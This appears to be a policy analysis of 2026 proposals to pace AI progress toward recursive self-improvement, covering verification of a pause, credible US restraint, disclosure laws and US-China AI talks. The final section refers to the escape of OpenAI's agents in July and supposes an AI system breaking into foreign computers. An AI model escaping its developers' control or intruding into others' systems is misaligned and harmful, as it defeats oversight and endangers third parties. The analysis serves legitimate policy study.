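Fudenberg and Koh note that Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. In *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, Cheng (2026) questioned whether this was a turning point, since other forces were still pushing for speed. The White House accord that leading companies signed on 29 September is some evidence for both views. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. But in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026)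 summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law that would include a speed limit to prevent full RSI. Amodei also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Calling a pause infeasible is consistent with the June post, since systems for verifying one still did not exist, but calling it undesirable is harder to reconcile with that post, because Anthropic had said that the option of a temporary pause would be good for the world. A Chinese analyst who had taken the June offer seriously would now have reason to doubt that Anthropic wanted a pause on any terms, although it still wanted a slower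 pace.

### Who gains from a slower pace

Critics cited by Fudenberg and Koh warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) raises a related objection to letting the industry police itself, though he agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for the race to slow down.

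Amodei has a partial reply to this objection, because he wants governments to impose rules on every leading company, including his own. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* had already proposed in June that independent testers examine every model above a threshold of computing power. Small developers would be exempt, but a challenger would have to undergo testing once it reached the frontier. A self-interested proposal may still be a good one, and the objection is strongest against rules that the leading companies write and enforce themselves.

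Whether pacing protects the leader also depends on what the rules limit. Suppose one company's capability is 100 and another's is 80, and each can add 10 a year. If a rule limits both to that rate, the gap stays at 20. If the rule instead forbids models above 110, the leader reaches the limit after one year and its competitor after three, which closes the gap. Amodei proposed limiting the rate of progress, while Pachocki of OpenAI proposed limiting the capability of new models. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, a firm that is behind keeps racing until it catches up.

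Governments face the same choice between limiting the rate of progress and limiting capability. Beijing would have little reason to accept a limit on the rate, because it would preserve an American lead. A limit on capability would let China catch up, which many people in Washington want to prevent. Amodei presented pacing as compatible with keeping the American lead, so his plan may have been easier to support in Washington than in Beijing.

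In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects to Anthropic's wider strategy of leading the industry in order to set an example on safety. He argues that Anthropic encourages others to race to superintelligence by racing there itself. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, and that a company can set an example without leading, though less powerfully. But Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that fear of China does not rule out caution, since the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

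### Checking that others have slowed down

Anthropic acknowledged that cheating on a pause would be tempting and hard to detect. Whoever kept going could take the lead, a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and the chips and data that training requires also have many ordinary uses. Anthropic cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union as proof that rivals can verify an agreement about complex technology, but noted that such arrangements took decades to build. Fudenberg and Koh's work on hidden capabilities, described earlier, also suggests that secrecy would make pacing harder to sustain.

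The blog Continuations suggests that the United States and China limit how much computing capacity they add. It argues that self-improvement needs so much new capacity that even a coarse agreement would delay it significantly. Such a limit would be easier to check than a ban on certain kinds of research, because large data centres are hard to hide. But developers could move existing chips to automated research or find algorithms that need fewer of them. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August, its researchers used nearly as much computing power as before, mostly on other models.

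Another response is to put people inside the companies. Amodei compares his evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. Such evaluators could notice a forbidden training run that no satellite would reveal. The arrangement would work best between American companies. Beijing would have little reason to trust an American evaluator's report on Anthropic, and it would be reluctant to let foreigners inspect Zhipu. Using inspectors from both countries might solve the problem of trust, but it would increase the reluctance to admit foreigners, because the inspectors could steal secrets.

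IFP, an American think tank, recommends using official talks with China to develop joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capability and to prepare ways of verifying them. It also wants countries with national AI institutes to develop verification technology together. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* summarises the reasoning: there is good evidence of rapid progress towards automated research, but it is less clear how much this will speed up AI or how dangerous it will be. Preparation is worthwhile despite that uncertainty, because tools that take years to build will not be ready in an emergency unless work on them starts beforehand.

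### Promising not to abuse an advantage

A government that expects the United States to win the AI race may worry more about what happens afterwards than about the speed of the race. In their February 2026 paper, Patell and Guest ask how Washington could reassure such a government of its restraint, meaning that the United States would not threaten another country's survival even if AI made that easy. A country could show this restraint while developing AI at full speed.

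Patell and Guest argue that such restraint would benefit the United States, because a frightened adversary might attack before the Americans gained their advantage, or take reckless risks with its own AI to keep up. They note that the United States sometimes accepted similar limits during the Cold War by designing its nuclear forces for stability rather than to win a nuclear war.

They identify two obstacles. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that the gains from breaking the promise may become enormous. Suppose a president would lose 10 in reputation by breaking the promise and gain only 5 by abusing today's advantage. The promise is then credible, but it would stop being credible if a future AI system raised the gain to 500. An aggressive government could therefore make the promise, wait until it had the system, and then break it. American voters might not even punish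 a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary.

The second obstacle, the type shift problem, is that intentions may change. If each presidential election had a 20% chance of producing a government willing to abuse the advantage, the chance of getting through three elections without one would be about 51%. A foreign government may also expect overwhelming power to change the intentions of whoever holds it.

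The costly signals discussed earlier can help only if the sacrifice is large enough and lasts long enough. Patell and Guest therefore consider "foreclosure guarantees", actions that would make it very difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten its rivals' survival later. These could include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that guide AI models, and using hardware to keep AI systems from having certain capabilities. A new government could rewrite the rules. Hardware limits might be harder to undo, but foreign inspectors would need a way to check them without learning military secrets.

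Patell and Guest think reassurance would be hardest if everyone were certain that the United States would gain the advantage. It would be easier if rivals doubted this or expected to catch up, because reassurance would then only have to reduce their fear somewhat and for a while. Anthropic's prediction of a durable American lead takes away both of these reasons for rivals to be less afraid. A company that announces such a lead therefore makes it harder for its own government to reassure Beijing.

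### Silence, publication and required reports

Companies and governments also have to decide how much to publish about automated research. Three policies are possible, and existing law only partly implements the third.

If a company announces nothing, a foreign government can learn about its work only from spies and what is visible from outside. A company that slowed down without telling anyone would also give its rivals no reason to slow down.

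A rival learns more from voluntary publication, but a company can stop publishing just as its research begins to accelerate, when the figures would matter most. OpenAI warned in December 2025 that RSI could be dangerous if researchers did not share information about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). Mandatory tracking of progress towards RSI would make sharing that information a legal duty.

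Current state laws focus on safety procedures. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes their main requirements. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to produce safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. A foreign government would learn from these frameworks and reports how a company claims to manage danger, but not how much of its research is done by AI.

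| Policy | What a foreign government learns | What it still has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | What it can see from outside or steal | How fast research is moving, and whether anyone has slowed down |
| Voluntary publication | The figures a company chooses to release | What the company left out, and whether it will keep publishing |
| California and New York laws | Safety procedures and some serious incidents | How much AI speeds up research |
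| Public, mandatory reports on automation | Comparable figures from every large developer | What secret government programmes are doing, and what the leader would do with its advantage |

Required reports would be more informative than announcements because companies could not time them to impress investors and could be penalized for false ones. The reports could confirm that a company had slowed down, or alarm a rival by showing that every American company was accelerating. If companies reported only to Washington, Beijing would learn little except that the American government was following the work closely, which might make the companies look more like parts of the state. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests a compromise, since it made the speed of progress public but left out details that could help competitors.

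The lead lawmakers behind three state disclosure laws on advanced AI want more than disclosure. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in early September, they asked companies to agree on a framework for pacing. They thought coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

### Two accounts of the same talks

After President Xi's state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September 2026, both governments announced a dialogue about AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the American version, and *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (Xinhua, 2026) gives the Chinese one.

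| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Topic | Risks and benefits of "SI" | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For AI incidents |

The White House said both countries had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, but Xinhua's list does not mention this. Researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so an official reading the two versions could not tell whether the governments planned to discuss such systems or AI in general. Neither version mentions automated research or a slower pace. Berkowitz adds that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each country would tell the other.

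Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that on the same day Trump told a wider meeting of Asian and Pacific leaders that he opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. Wanting an agreement with China is consistent with opposing global rules, but Trump's remarks do not make clear whether the guardrails would restrict what American companies build.

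Treasury Secretary Bessent then said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither government explained how this would work. The agreement would also leave companies free to automate their research. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the United States had tightened limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting.

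### Did the warnings help bring about the talks?

The warnings preceded the dialogue between the United States and China but may not have led to it. Anthropic warned about self-improvement in June, employees asked for an international effort in July, and Amodei called for global coordination on 12 September. The two countries announced their dialogue two weeks later. In November Amodei welcomed the incident channel.

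But his essay came too late to have started the talks. IFP's recommendations, online by August, already referred to a dialogue on AI between the two governments. Both accounts of the September agreement gave a date for the "next" meeting, which implies that officials had met before. The warning in June might have come early enough to matter, but no public document from either government cites it as a reason for the talks.

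The leaders' statements do not suggest they were responding to American companies. Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), and had said that beating China mattered most. Chinese regulators had been writing about losing control of AI since 2024, and Global Times denounced Amodei's essay less than two weeks before the agreement. The *Qiushi* article on the dangers of an intelligence explosion appeared only in November.

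The escape of OpenAI's agents in July is at least as plausible a cause. The two governments agreed on a channel for incidents, which would be useful if an AI system broke into foreign computers and the victim suspected an attack by the other state. It would be much less useful for managing a gradual acceleration of research. Bessent focused on the channel in meetings with Chinese officials the weekend before the summit. He may have had such incidents in mind, but he could also have meant cyberattacks by people. Notes from those meetings could show whether anyone raised self-improvement. Until they are public, the best-supported conclusion is that the companies' announcements did not stop the two governments from talking, and that their warnings may have helped keep AI on the agenda.
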